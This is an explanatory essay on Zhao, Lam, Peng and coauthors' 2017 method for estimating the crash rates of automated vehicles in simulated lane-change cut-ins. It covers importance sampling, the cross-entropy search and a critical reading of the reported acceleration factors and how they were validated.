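# Accelerated evaluation of automated vehicles in lane-change scenarios, by Ding Zhao, Henry Lam, Huei Peng and coauthors

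## Why crash rates are slow to measure on the road, and the Michigan work up to 2015

An automated vehicle does some or all of the driving itself, and someone has to estimate how often it will crash before it goes on sale. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to do this in simulation. They studied cut-ins, in which a human driver changes lanes into the space directly ahead of the vehicle under test. They made dangerous cut-ins much more common in the simulation than on the road, then corrected the results mathematically to account for this. Their test vehicle was a simulated car with automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set time gap to the vehicle in front. For that car, they reported needing about 2,000 to 20,000 times fewer miles than an equally precise estimate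 would take from naturalistic driving (ordinary people driving as they normally do).

Zhao and colleagues published the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*, online on 5 August 2016 and in print in March 2017. Six of the seven authors worked at the University of Michigan. The seventh, Christopher Pan, worked at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which funded the work. The paper is known partly for how much testing it saves and partly for using tools from other fields. Its main statistical technique, importance sampling, was already used to study rare events in reliability, finance, insurance and telecommunications. The Michigan group say they were the first to use it, together with a search procedure called the cross-entropy method, to build safety tests for automated vehicles.

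Huei Peng, the senior figure in the group, was a control engineer who finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 1992 and joined Michigan's mechanical engineering department in 1993. According to Michigan Engineering's *Remembering Huei Peng* (2022), his research centred on adaptive control (controllers that adjust themselves as conditions change) and optimal control (controllers that choose the inputs that best meet a set objective), mostly for vehicles and transport systems. From December 2015 to December 2021 he directed Mcity, the university's public-private partnership for mobility research, which runs a test facility for connected and automated vehicles. He died in November 2022.

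Ding Zhao, the first author, was Peng's doctoral student. His dissertation, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2016), covers the driver models, the simulations and the earlier versions of the method at greater length. Henry Lam contributed the statistical expertise. He had trained as an actuary and then as a statistician, and had coauthored a 2012 survey of importance sampling for rare events. He came to Michigan in 2015 and sat on Zhao's doctoral committee. Of the other coauthors, Shan Bao studied driver behaviour, Kazutoshi Nobukawa modelled collision avoidance systems, and David LeBlanc was first author of the report on an earlier road trial of crash warnings.

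### How many miles it takes

Crash rates are slow to measure on the road because crashes are rare per mile driven. In 2013, vehicles in the United States travelled 2.99 trillion miles and had 5.7 million police-reported crashes and 30,057 fatal ones. Zhao and colleagues put this at one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles and one fatal crash per 99 million. At the average of 14,012 miles a year, a driver would go 38 years before having a police-reported crash and nearly 7,000 before having a fatal one.

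One crash is not enough to estimate a vehicle's crash rate. A vehicle that crashes once in its first million miles might have a true average of one crash per 300,000 miles or one per five million, and a single crash does little to show which. A better estimate requires driving more miles and counting more crashes. The equivalent in computer simulation is crude Monte Carlo, which draws random cases at their natural frequency, runs each one, and measures the fraction that end in a crash. The method is simple and unbiased, and the number of runs it needs is easy to calculate.

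Let γ be the probability that a single test ends in the event of interest, say a crash. After n independent tests, the fraction that ended in a crash is an estimate of γ with variance γ(1 − γ)/n. What matters is the error relative to γ, since being wrong by one in a million is trivial if γ is one in ten and hopeless if γ is one in ten million. So Zhao and colleagues took half the width of the confidence interval, divided it by γ, and required the result to stay below a chosen limit β. That gives the number of tests:

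n ≥ (z²/β²) × (1 − γ)/γ

Here β is the relative error the tester will accept, and z is the number of standard deviations for the chosen confidence level, 1.28 for 80% and 1.96 for 95%. As γ approaches zero, n grows in proportion to 1/γ.

The paper required 80% confidence and an error within 20%. With z = 1.28 and β = 0.2, the first factor is about 41, so n is about 41/γ. Since a fraction γ of those tests end in the event, the tester has to see about 41 events, however rare they are. If each mile counts as one test and the vehicle crashes as often as the 2013 average, 41 police-reported crashes would take about 22 million miles and 41 fatal crashes about 4 billion. These mileages follow from the formula but do not appear in the paper.

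This is also a loose standard. For 95% confidence and an error within 10%, the same formula gives about 384 events, or 38 billion miles for fatal crashes. Zhao defended the 80% confidence level with a numerical example. Above 80%, the number of tests kept rising but the actual error fell only slowly. He left testers to choose a level based on their time and budget. Showing that a vehicle is safe also takes more driving if it crashes less often, so one that crashes half as often as human drivers needs twice as many miles.

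### Four ways of testing, and what was wrong with them

Zhao and colleagues sorted the existing ways of evaluating automated vehicles into four, and some of the work they criticised was their own.

Road trials are the most direct method. In a naturalistic field operational test, researchers fit instruments to vehicles and have people drive them normally for months or years. These trials are realistic, but they need too many miles and are expensive. Zhao and colleagues quote an estimate by Akamatsu and coauthors that such a trial "cannot be conducted with less than $10,000,000". The trials listed in the dissertation fall short of the mileage needed. A Michigan trial of integrated crash warnings covered about 213,000 miles in cars and 602,000 in heavy trucks. Google's self-driving cars had logged nearly 1.3 million miles by December 2015, a distance in which average human drivers would have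 two or three police-reported crashes. The largest trial, Michigan's Safety Pilot Model Deployment, covered more than 34 million miles with about 2,800 vehicles. On the arithmetic above, that would be enough to measure police-reported crashes, but it is less than a hundredth of the distance needed for fatal ones. The project was also designed to test wireless communication between vehicles, and people drove them.

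Regulators and consumer bodies mostly use a fixed test matrix, a list of set scenarios that every vehicle goes through. As of 2013, the European New Car Assessment Programme's protocol for emergency braking had three: the vehicle ahead is stationary, moves slowly at constant speed, or brakes at a constant rate. An American industry programme drew up 26 track tests for forward collision warnings, which took two to four weeks in all. Such tests are quick and repeatable, but manufacturers know them in advance and can tune a vehicle to pass. Zhao argued that this matters more once software decides how a vehicle behaves. He also objected that test designers usually pick scenarios from databases of past crashes, nearly all of them caused by human drivers, while an automated vehicle may fail in situations where people do not. This second objection seems at least as serious. Even with a fair set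 of scenarios, it is unclear how a vehicle's score relates to its crashes per mile.

In Monte Carlo simulation based on driving data, researchers record how people drive, build a random model from the recordings, and test a simulated automated vehicle in the situations the model generates. This keeps the tests tied to real driving. Peng and his student Yang had used this approach, with a driver model that could make mistakes, to evaluate collision warnings. Woodrooffe and colleagues generated 1.5 million forward-collision scenarios from naturalistic conflicts to assess braking systems on heavy trucks. Simulation is much cheaper than a fleet of cars, but the formula for n still applies, and nearly all the computing time goes to uneventful driving. Zhao noted that this inefficiency matters most when the simulation includes a real component or a human driver, since the approach may then save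 no time.

Worst-case search uses optimal control to find the sequence of disturbances, such as steering inputs, that brings a mathematical model of the vehicle and its controller closest to an accident. Peng had helped to develop this approach, publishing a worst-case evaluation method with Ma in 1999. Ma first applied it to the rollover and jackknifing of articulated vehicles, which he set up as a game between two players, one choosing the control inputs and the other the disturbances. Later Michigan work extended the search to integrated chassis control, which coordinates a car's stability systems.

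Zhao and colleagues objected that the search ignores how likely the worst case is. A design that fails terribly once in a billion miles can look worse than one that fails moderately every week, so the results are a poor basis for comparing two vehicles. Zhao added that the optimiser works best with an explicit model of the controller, but testers are more likely to receive a modern automated vehicle as a black box containing millions of lines of code.

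Road trials and Monte Carlo simulation gave a crash rate, but they were slow. The fixed matrix and the worst-case search were fast but gave no crash rate. The Michigan group wanted to get a crash rate quickly, but their first attempt was also fast without giving one.

### The two conference papers of 2015

That attempt was *Accelerated evaluation of automated vehicles using extracted naturalistic driving data*, which Zhao, Peng and four of the later coauthors, but not Lam, presented at a vehicle dynamics symposium in 2015. The paper is about car-following and does not use importance sampling. In its simulations, three vehicles drive in a line, with the automated vehicle between two human-driven ones.

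The group modelled the leading driver from recordings of 108 people who had driven about 213,000 miles in total. Every 0.3 seconds the model draws a new acceleration at random, with odds that depend on the current speed and acceleration. The draw is usually close to zero because people mostly cruise. To speed up the evaluation, the group deleted the most common transitions, which they called "common but boring". According to the dissertation, they removed 99.5% of the high-probability data. The resulting leader sped up and braked more often and more harshly than any ordinary driver. For the vehicle behind, they used Yang and Peng's error-prone driver model, in which the driver can misjudge closing speed, react late or look away from the road.

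They then tried two automated vehicles, with emergency braking loosely based on a Volvo V60 and an Infiniti M37S. The design with the more aggressive braking went further, on average, before hitting the vehicle ahead. Both designs were hit from behind about equally often, which the researchers attributed to errors by the drivers behind. Those errors accounted for at least 96% of the rear crashes for each design.

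To estimate how much faster the simulation produced crashes than normal driving, the group replaced the automated vehicle with a simulated human driver behind the same harshly driven lead vehicle. This pair crashed once every 6.98 miles. The group took the national average to be one crash per 0.27 million miles, which made the simulation roughly 38,000 times faster. In his dissertation, Zhao compared the same 6.98 miles with the rate of police-reported rear-end crashes, adjusted for unreported ones, and got a factor of about 58,500.

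The factor was poorly justified, since it could rise by half with no change to the simulation. Deleting common situations changes the probability of every situation that remains. The method didn't track the size of that change, so nobody could convert crashes in the harsh simulation into crashes on the road. Using the factor from the human-driven pair would not help either, because a harsher lead vehicle need not multiply an automated vehicle's crashes by the same amount as a human driver's. Zhao conceded that the method gave a relative score between vehicles, but perhaps not an accurate crash rate.

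Lam joined for the next paper, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Lane Change Scenarios*, which all seven authors presented at a conference of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers later in 2015. It moved from car-following to cut-ins, which are statistically simpler because the model draws the conditions of the lane change once, at the moment it happens, while car-following needs a fresh draw at every time step. The group also replaced the deletion of safe cases with importance sampling. They drew dangerous cut-ins more often than they occur and weighted each result to correct for this, so that the average estimated the real rate. This fixed the main defect of the car-following paper. The abstract reports a gain of "at least 100 times".

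Zhao's dissertation describes the hand-tuned method more fully and reports larger reductions in the miles needed. Zhao reported that the accelerated simulation needed about 6,300 times fewer miles than naturalistic driving to estimate the crash rate, and about 9,700 times fewer to estimate the rate of moderate-to-fatal injuries. He also ran the slower simulation at natural frequencies, and the two estimates converged. This check was not possible in the car-following work.

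But the tester still had to decide how far to exaggerate the danger. Two numbers controlled this, one for the gap the cutting-in driver leaves and one for how fast that gap is closing, and Zhao set them by hand at 0.3 and 0.8. Exaggerating too little, or in the wrong respect, loses most of the saving in testing time. Settings that work well for one vehicle may also work badly for another, or for a different measure, such as near misses instead of crashes. Each new design or measure could therefore require more trial and error, using up some of the time the method was meant to save. In 2015 the group still lacked a procedure that would find good settings automatically from a small number of simulations.

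## The 2016–2017 paper's model of cut-ins and its sampling method

The journal paper supplied that procedure. To search for good settings, the group first needed a probability model of how people cut in, which they built from recordings of about 174,000 real cut-ins.

### The driving data

The recordings came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, the Ann Arbor trial of wireless communication between vehicles. The University of Michigan's transportation research institute ran the trial, as Bezzina and Sayer (2015) describe in *Safety Pilot Model Deployment*. It launched the trial in August 2012 and recruited mainly parents of children at six public schools, then staff of the university's health system and engineering college. Of the trial's 2,842 vehicles, 2,450 had only a basic device that broadcast data such as speed and location, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, which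 sponsored the trial. Zhao and colleagues took their cut-ins from about 1.33 million miles driven by 98 sedans with a full data recorder and a Mobileye camera system, which measured the distance to the vehicle ahead and tracked the lane markings.

The volunteers, mostly parents and university staff, drove the cars that other people cut in front of. The drivers cutting in were whoever else was on the road, so the volunteers' backgrounds matter only a little, because the speed at which a gap closes depends on both drivers. Bezzina and Sayer also count 98 Michigan recorders in cars whose add-on devices could warn of a forward collision. If these are the same cars, as seems likely from the number, the volunteers could get warnings that ordinary drivers lack, though only about other vehicles with radios.

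The data include a lane change whenever the other car's centre line crossed the lane marking. Zhao and colleagues kept the 403,581 lane changes in which both vehicles were travelling at 2 to 40 metres per second (about 4 to 89 mph) and were 0.1 to 75 metres apart. The camera's distance error was about 5% at 45 metres and 10% at 90. The gap was closing in 173,692 of these lane changes (43%), and the model uses only those. The figure appears elsewhere in the paper as 173,592, probably a typing error. The 98 cars met a closing cut-in about every 7.6 miles.

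U.S. DOT has published two months of the trial's data, without video and with the ends of each trip removed. Outsiders can check parts of the model against this data, but there is too little of it to rebuild the whole set of lane changes.

### From recordings to random cut-ins

The model describes each cut-in by the other car's speed, the range and the time to collision at the moment that car crosses the lane marking. The range is the distance from the rear of that car to the front of the tested vehicle, and the time to collision is the range divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

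Dangerous cut-ins have short ranges and short times to collision, so their values cluster near zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore modelled the reciprocals of both quantities. Times to collision of 10, 1 and 0.5 seconds, for example, become 0.1, 1 and 2 per second. The reciprocals for ordinary cut-ins are near zero, and those for dangerous ones spread out along a tail to the right. Standard probability distributions have tails like this, and a tester can make dangerous cut-ins more common by stretching the tail.

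The model generates a cut-in in four steps:

1. Draw the speed of the cutting-in car from the recorded speeds, which form two humps, one for local roads and one for highways.
2. Draw the inverse range from a Pareto distribution, which has a long, slowly falling tail.
3. Draw the inverse time to collision from an exponential distribution, whose tail falls faster. Its mean, λ, depends on the speed from step 1 and gets smaller as speed rises.
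4. Divide the inverse time to collision by the inverse range, which gives the closing speed, and add this to the speed of the cutting-in car. The sum is the speed of the tested vehicle.

If r is the inverse range and y the inverse time to collision, the two fitted densities are:

f(r) = (1/σ) × (1 + k(r − μ)/σ)^(−1 − 1/k)

f(y) = (1/λ) × e^(−y/λ)

Here k, σ and μ set the shape, scale and starting point of the Pareto distribution. Speed had little effect on the range, so the model uses one Pareto distribution for all speeds. Zhao and colleagues chose this type of distribution with a Matlab package that compared 17 types using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters.

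For the inverse time to collision, the Pareto and exponential distributions scored within 0.23% of each other, and the group chose the exponential because it is simpler. The choice may matter more than it seems, because statisticians usually judge the criterion by the absolute gap between two scores, and with this many cut-ins 0.23% could be a large gap. The two distributions also differ most in the far tail, where the crashes are.

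The model assumes that the cutting-in driver holds a constant speed after crossing the lane marking. It therefore leaves out the driver who cuts in closely and then brakes for a queue, which is probably one of the more dangerous cases.

The model also assumes that range and time to collision are independent at any given speed. Zhao and colleagues based this on a plot in which the distribution of times to collision barely changed from one range interval to the next. Ordinary cut-ins make up nearly all the data, so the plot mostly reflects them, and independence can still fail at the extremes. A range of 60 metres with a time to collision of 1 second would need a closing speed of 60 metres per second, or 134 mph. The paper cuts off its fitted distributions at physical limits, but it gives no rule for two draws that are each within those limits but together imply an impossible speed.

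The model assumes that an automated vehicle would meet the same cut-ins as the drivers of the 98 sedans. That may not hold, because a car that keeps a longer gap, for example, leaves more room for others to move into.

Only these draws are random, and the three numbers determine the outcome of the simulation. The problem is to find the total probability of the cut-ins that end in a crash.

### Weighting the results

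Let x be the three numbers that describe a cut-in, and let f(x) be their natural probability density. Let I(x) be 1 if the cut-in ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The crash probability γ is then E_f[I(x)], the average of I(x) over cut-ins drawn from f.

Importance sampling draws the cut-ins from a different density, f*, that makes crashes more common. Multiplying and dividing by f* inside the integral shows how to correct for this:

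γ = E_f[I(x)] = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/f*(x)] f*(x) dx = E_f*[I(x) L(x)]

The weight L(x) = f(x)/f*(x) is the likelihood ratio. If a cut-in is 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, a crash from it counts as one thousandth of a crash. The tester adds up the weights of all the crashes and divides by the number of tests. Zhao and colleagues did not change the distribution of the cutting-in car's speed, so it cancels out of L, leaving only the distributions they did change, those of inverse range and inverse time to collision.

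The correction works only if f* is above zero for every crash that can happen under f, because weighting cannot account for a kind of crash that the test can never generate. The paper's formula for this condition is right, but the sentence introducing it swaps the two densities. The density f* can be zero for cut-ins that do not end in a crash, and ideally the test would skip all of them.

Any f* that meets the condition gives the right answer on average, but some need far more tests than others. The sample-size formula for crude Monte Carlo becomes:

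n ≥ (z²/β²) × (E_f*[I(x) L(x)²]/γ² − 1)

At natural frequencies, L is always 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The fewest tests are needed when every test contributes about the same amount to the estimate. Most tests contribute nothing if there is too little exaggeration. Too much exaggeration makes nearly every test produce a crash, but the weights are then so uneven that a few crashes dominate the total.

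Zhao ran into this problem in his dissertation when he took the distribution he had tuned by hand for crashes and used it to count conflicts, in which the tested vehicle comes within 30 feet of the car that has cut in. Crude Monte Carlo reached the required precision after 5,900 tests, while sampling from the hand-tuned distribution had not reached it after 100,000.

In theory there is a perfect choice of f*, which is the natural distribution restricted to the cut-ins that crash:

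f*(x) = f(x)/γ if the cut-in crashes, and 0 otherwise

Every test then ends in a crash and has a weight of exactly γ, so a single test gives the exact answer. Statisticians call this the zero-variance distribution. A tester can't use it directly, because its formula contains γ, the number the tester is trying to find, and requires knowing in advance exactly which cut-ins end in a crash. It is still a useful target, since a good f* should be close to it.

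### Searching for the altered distribution

The cross-entropy method, which Rubinstein first proposed, looks for the closest match to the zero-variance distribution within a chosen family of distributions. Call a member of the family f_θ, where θ is the setting to adjust. The method measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(f_zv/f_θ) over cases drawn from the zero-variance distribution f_zv. Only the f_θ part of this depends on θ, so making the mismatch as small as possible is the same as making the following as large as possible:

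∫ I(x) f(x) log f_θ(x) dx

The unknown γ drops out because it is only a constant factor. This leaves a sum over crashes, which a tester can estimate by importance sampling. The search runs a batch of simulations with the current settings and weights each crash by L. It then picks the θ that would have made those weighted crashes most likely and uses it for the next batch.

Zhao and colleagues built their family by exponential change of measure, which multiplies a density by a growing exponential and rescales it so that the total probability is 1. Applied to an exponential distribution, this gives another exponential distribution with a different mean. They wrote the new mean as λ − θ, so a negative θ stretches the tail towards danger:

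f_θ(y) = [1/(λ − θ)] × e^(−y/(λ − θ))

The distribution still starts at zero, and only its mean shifts.

This does not work for the Pareto distribution of inverse range, whose tail falls so slowly that multiplying it by a growing exponential gives an infinite total unless the tester cuts off the tail. Even with the cut-off, the search would have no simple formula. The group instead found the exponential distribution closest to the Pareto and stretched that. The numerator of the likelihood ratio is still the true Pareto density, so the substitution does not bias the result, but it can reduce efficiency. Far enough out, the exponential tail drops below the Pareto tail, so extremely short ranges can be rarer in the test than on the road and carry very large weights when they occur. The cut-off at 0.1 metres keeps those weights finite.

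With exponential distributions, each round of the search comes down to one line of arithmetic. For the inverse time to collision it is:

new θ = Σ L(x_j) I(x_j) (λ − y_j) / Σ L(x_j) I(x_j)

The sums run over the simulations in the batch. The new mean, λ − θ, equals the weighted average of y among the crashes. If that average is 0.9 per second in one batch, the next batch uses that value as its mean. The formula for inverse range has the same form. The formula for time to collision is only approximate when λ varies within a batch. This may make the settings less efficient but cannot bias the final estimate.

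Zhao and colleagues ran separate searches for low (5 to 15 metres per second), medium and high speeds. They simulated 100 cut-ins per round when the target was conflicts and 500 when it was crashes. For conflicts, they used the settings from the tenth round.

With unlimited simulations, one round would be enough, because the weighted average converges to the same value whichever distribution the batch came from. Further rounds help because later batches contain more crashes and give a less noisy average. Zhao notes that every batch needs at least one event; otherwise the formula divides zero by zero.

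### A worked example

In an invented example, simpler than the paper's model, the inverse time to collision alone determines whether a cut-in ends in a crash. On the road, this value follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 per second. The tested vehicle crashes whenever the value exceeds 1.2 per second, which corresponds to a time to collision below about 0.83 seconds.

The crash probability is γ = e^(−1.2/0.1) = e^(−12), or about 6.1 in a million. To meet the paper's standard of 80% confidence and 20% error, crude Monte Carlo needs about 41/γ tests, or 6.7 million.

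The zero-variance distribution is the same exponential moved along to start at 1.2, so its mean is 1.3. The family contains only exponentials that start at zero, and the cross-entropy method picks the one with the same mean, 1.3. In the paper's notation, θ is 0.1 − 1.3 = −1.2. About 40% of the tests now end in a crash, since e^(−1.2/1.3) is 0.40. The average of I × L² comes to about 17γ², so the tester needs about 41 × 16, or 660, tests. That is about 10,000 times fewer. Other means do worse:

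| Mean inverse time to collision in the test (per second) | Share of tests that crash | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (natural) | 0.0006% | 6.7 million |
| 0.5 | 9% | 1,200 |
| 1.3 (cross-entropy choice) | 40% | 660 |
| 13 | 91% | 2,900 |

Sampling inverse time to collision with a mean of 13 produces the most crashes but requires over four times as many tests as a mean of 1.3, because most of those crashes are far more extreme than anything likely on the road. Even with a mean of 1.3, many crashes add almost nothing to the estimate. On the road, 95% of crashes would have an inverse time to collision between 1.2 and 1.5. Only 54 of the 660 accelerated tests, about 8%, fall in that range, but they account for nearly all of the estimate. A crash at 1.2 has a weight of about one in 5,000, while a crash at 2.5 has a weight of about one in 800 million.

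The tester has to begin the search with a guess that already exaggerates the danger. In this example, a search that began at natural frequencies, with 500 tests per round, would have about a 0.3% chance of producing any crash in the first round.

The gain is smaller in real cases than in the example. In the paper's model, the crash boundary shifts with speed and range, but a single pair of settings has to cover a whole band of speeds. For example, the simulated car's emergency braking triggers at a time to collision that depends on the car's speed. The family also stretches range and time to collision separately, so it cannot concentrate on the particular combinations that cause crashes, and its exponential stand-in for the range fits less well than the exponential in the example. When Zhao used the search to estimate crashes, the number of simulated cut-ins fell from 6.13 million to 57,700,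 a factor of about 106.

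## The crash rates and acceleration factors reported in 2017

The factor of 106 is based on the number of simulated cut-ins, while the published acceleration factors, which range from 2,770 to 18,600, are based on miles. Their meaning depends on which car the group tested, which events it counted and how it measured distance.

### The simulated car

Zhao and colleagues tested one simulated car with two control systems. Adaptive cruise control drives the car in ordinary conditions, with a target gap of two seconds to the vehicle in front. It can brake or accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity (0.5 g). Zhao put most cruise control on sale at under 0.4 g. Emergency braking takes over when the time to collision drops below a threshold that depends on speed. The deceleration then increases by 16 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum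 of 10 metres per second squared.

The emergency braking imitates that of a 2011 Volvo V60. A researcher named Gorman worked out how the V60's system behaved from the German automobile club ADAC's track data, owner's manuals, Euro NCAP information and videos. Zhao and colleagues call their version an approximation and "not necessarily a good representation" of the braking in production cars. Zhao also warned readers not to take the results as a rigorous evaluation of any real model.

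The rest of the car is modelled more simply, without tyres, chassis or steering. It drives on a flat, straight road with good grip, and its acceleration follows the commanded value with a lag of 0.08 seconds. The paper describes no sensor errors, so the car always has the exact range and closing speed. The braking limit is unclear. The dissertation reports the same results but limits braking to 8 metres per second squared, because tyres and anti-lock brakes may not allow 10. At either limit, a car closing at 10 metres per second (22 mph) needs about 9 metres to avoid a collision, even if emergency braking starts at once.

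### Conflicts, crashes and injuries

Zhao and colleagues estimated the rates of three events. Each test starts when the other car crosses the lane marking and ends after eight seconds, or sooner if the event being studied occurs.

The zone that defines a conflict runs from 4 feet ahead of the other car's front bumper to 30 feet behind its rear bumper. Only the 30 feet (9.1 metres) behind the other car matter, because that car always merges in front. The definition ignores closing speed, so a car that slowly closes to within 29 feet counts the same as one that barely stops in time.

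A crash happens when the range falls below zero, so the lightest touch counts.

For injuries, the group used a formula from Kusano and Gabler for the probability that a crash injures the tested car's occupants moderately, severely or fatally:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.068 + 0.6234 − 0.1Δv))

Here Δv is the closing speed at impact in kilometres per hour. The probability of injury is about 1% at 20 km/h and 6% at 40 km/h, and reaches 50% at 67 km/h. Each crash adds its injury probability, multiplied by its likelihood ratio, to the total.

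Zhao and colleagues' use of the formula may overstate the danger. In crash research, Δv usually means the change in one vehicle's own speed during the impact. When two cars of equal mass collide, each car's Δv is roughly half the closing speed. If Kusano and Gabler used this definition, the estimated injury rate is too high, though the acceleration factor would probably change much less.

### Where the factors come from

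The paper's results, all at 80% confidence and a relative error of 20%, were:

| | Conflict | Crash | Moderate-to-fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles at natural frequencies | 45,300 | 47.1 million | 47.0 million |
| Miles in the accelerated test | 16.4 | 4,020 | 2,530 |
| Acceleration factor | 2,770 | 11,700 | 18,600 |

The two rows of mileage measure different things. For natural driving, the group multiplied the number of cut-ins by 7.64 miles, the average distance between closing cut-ins. For the accelerated test, they counted only the distance the car covered during the few seconds of each simulation, which was about 73 metres per cut-in in the conflict tests and about 112 metres in the crash tests.

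Each factor is therefore the product of two savings. One comes from importance sampling, which reduces the number of cut-ins, and the other from leaving out the driving between them. The paper gives the number of tests only for conflicts, but the dissertation has all three:

| | Conflict | Crash | Moderate-to-fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins at natural frequencies | 5,900 | 6.13 million | 6.12 million |
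| Cut-ins in the accelerated test | 364 | 57,700 | 36,300 |
| Saving from importance sampling | 16 times | 106 times | 169 times |
| Saving from skipped driving | 170 times | 110 times | 110 times |

For conflicts, most of the factor of 2,770 comes from starting the simulation at the moment of the cut-in, not from importance sampling. Any simulation that starts there gets the saving of 170, including crude Monte Carlo. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the acceleration comes from both sources, but they don't separate them. The combined factor is a fair comparison with driving on the road, but a poor measure of how much the new method improves on ordinary simulation, which needed only 16 times as many conflict tests.

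The tests would also take more work than the mileage suggests if they moved to a real track, as the group proposed, because a crew would have to bring both vehicles up to speed and into position every time. At one cut-in every five minutes, 57,700 cut-ins would take about 200 days of round-the-clock testing, though the measured distance is only 4,020 miles. The 364 conflict tests would take about 30 hours.

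The group attributed the higher factors for crashes and injuries to their rarity. This explains the difference between conflicts and crashes, since crude Monte Carlo needs many more tests for a rarer event. But it doesn't explain why injuries had a higher factor than crashes, because both needed about 6.1 million tests at natural frequencies. A more likely reason is that exaggerated cut-ins cause harder crashes, which have small likelihood ratios but high injury probabilities. Multiplying the two makes the contributions of different crashes more even.

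### The cost of the search

The accelerated mileage also leaves out the simulations used to find the settings. For conflicts, this took about 1,000 simulations if the ten rounds of 100 were run only once, or 3,000 if each of the three speed bands had its own ten rounds, as the paper's description suggests. Both totals exceed the 364 tests that followed.

If a search run covers as much distance as a test run, including the search lowers the acceleration factor for conflicts from 2,770 to about 740 with one search, or about 300 with three. The reduction in the number of simulations falls from 16-fold to about 4-fold with one search, or 2-fold with three. Crude Monte Carlo would have been nearly as quick for an event as common as a conflict.

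The search affects the acceleration factor less for crashes. Neither the paper nor the dissertation gives the number of rounds, but ten rounds of 500 in each speed band would add 15,000 simulations, about a quarter as many as the 57,700 tests, and would lower the factor from 11,700 to about 9,300. The injury estimate reused the crash settings, so it needed no separate search.

The search roughly halved the number of tests needed with Zhao's hand-tuned settings, from 114,000 to 57,700 for crashes and from 74,100 to 36,300 for injuries. The hand-tuned figures exclude the trial and error of tuning. A factor of two is modest, and conflicts are a stronger argument for the search, because the hand-tuned settings had done worse there than no acceleration.

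The search also made lane changes more dangerous in different ways for conflicts and crashes. For conflicts, it shortened the ranges and left the times to collision almost unchanged. It raised the mean inverse range by about 0.12 per metre, which puts typical ranges at 8 metres or less, just inside the 9.1-metre zone. For crashes, it barely changed the ranges but shortened the times to collision by amounts that differed across the three speed bands. Zhao and colleagues explain that a conflict depends directly on range, while the emergency braking that prevents crashes depends mainly on time to collision.

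### What the agreement between simulations checked

The group also simulated each event at natural frequencies and found that the two estimates converged. They presented this as demonstrating the method's "performance and credibility".

The slow and fast simulations used the same fitted distributions of cut-ins and tested the same simulated car. Their results agreed, which shows that the likelihood ratios corrected the exaggeration properly and that the code had no serious error. If the fitted distributions produced ten times too many deadly cut-ins, both simulations would be wrong by the same amount and would still agree. The paper does not compare any simulated crash rate with crashes on the road.

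The paper shows the crash rate only on a graph, but it can be estimated from the number of tests. At the chosen precision, crude Monte Carlo stops after about 41 crashes. Forty-one crashes in 6.13 million cut-ins is about 6.7 per million, or one per 150,000 cut-ins. Over the 47.1 million miles simulated, that is one crash per 1.15 million miles. Both estimates carry the simulation's sampling error of up to about 20%.

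At that rate, the 1.33 million miles of recordings would contain only about one cut-in bad enough to make the simulated car crash, and there is a 31% chance that they would contain none. The crash rate therefore depends almost entirely on extrapolating the fitted curves beyond the data. The data support the conflict rate much better. By the same arithmetic, about one cut-in in 145 leads to a conflict, so the recordings would contain about 1,200 such cut-ins.

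A small change in the shape of the tail can greatly change the crash rate. In the invented example with a crash threshold of 1.2 per second, the exponential distribution gives a crash probability of 6.1 per million. A Pareto distribution with the same mean and a shape parameter of 0.05 gives 56 per million, about nine times as high, even though the share of cut-ins above any given value differs by at most about 1.2 percentage points between the two distributions. Both types of distribution fitted the group's data about equally well.

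The crash search gives another reason for caution. It matches the mean inverse range to that of the crashes, and the mean barely changed, so crashes in the model must have happened at roughly ordinary ranges. At those ranges, a crash usually takes a very large difference in speed. If it braked fully from the start, the simulated car could avoid hitting a vehicle 30 metres ahead at closing speeds up to about 20 metres per second (45 mph), though emergency braking may start later, so some crashes would happen at lower closing speeds. Drivers do sometimes pull out of a slow lane in front of much faster traffic, but the model may produce such cut-ins more often than they happen on the road because it draws range and time to collision independently.

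National figures allow a rough check of the simulated crash rate, though the paper doesn't make one. It cites an estimate of 240,000 to 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year in the United States. Americans drove 2.99 trillion miles in 2013, so that is one crash per 4.9 to 12.5 million miles. The simulated car crashed about four to eleven times as often, even though the national figure also includes sideswipes.

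Part of the gap arises because the simulation counts even the lightest contact as a crash, while Zhao notes that about half of all real crashes go unreported. The simulated car is also at a disadvantage because it can only brake, and reacts only after the other car has crossed the line, whereas a human driver may see the cut-in coming or steer away. The rest of the gap could come from too many extreme cut-ins in the tail of the fitted distribution, but the paper has no data that would separate these explanations. The crash rate is therefore better read as a property of this model than as a forecast for a real car.

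Zhao and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits. They suggested using commercial vehicle simulation software for more accuracy, and hoped to build a more comprehensive model of human drivers as more data came in. They also planned to try other families of sampling distributions, which might raise the acceleration factors further. They proposed extending the method from cut-ins to car-following, lane departure and pedestrian avoidance, and using it in driving simulators, on test tracks and in simulations that include real hardware. They did not propose checking the simulated crash rate against real crashes.

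### The Mcity white paper

In May 2017, two months after the paper appeared in print, Mcity published *From the Lab to the Street* (Zhao and Peng, 2017), a white paper for a general audience. Zhao and Peng compared accelerated evaluation with corrosion testing, in which carmakers use salt and humidity to produce years of rust in a short time. They reported that their method could reduce testing by a factor of 300 to 100,000, so that 1,000 test miles would stand in for 300,000 to 100 million miles on the road.

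This range is much wider than the cut-in paper's, where the factors all lie between 2,770 and 18,600. The white paper covers two scenarios, cut-ins and car-following, so both ends of its range must come from the group's work on car-following.

Zhao and Peng also wrote that the approach could remove "up to 99.9 percent" of the cost and time. That corresponds to a factor of 1,000, but their range runs from 300, which saves 99.67%, to 100,000, which saves 99.999%. Even the lowest cut-in factor, 2,770, saves 99.96%. These are savings in miles, and cost need not fall in proportion, because a tester still has to collect the naturalistic driving data, build the model and, on a track, set up every cut-in.

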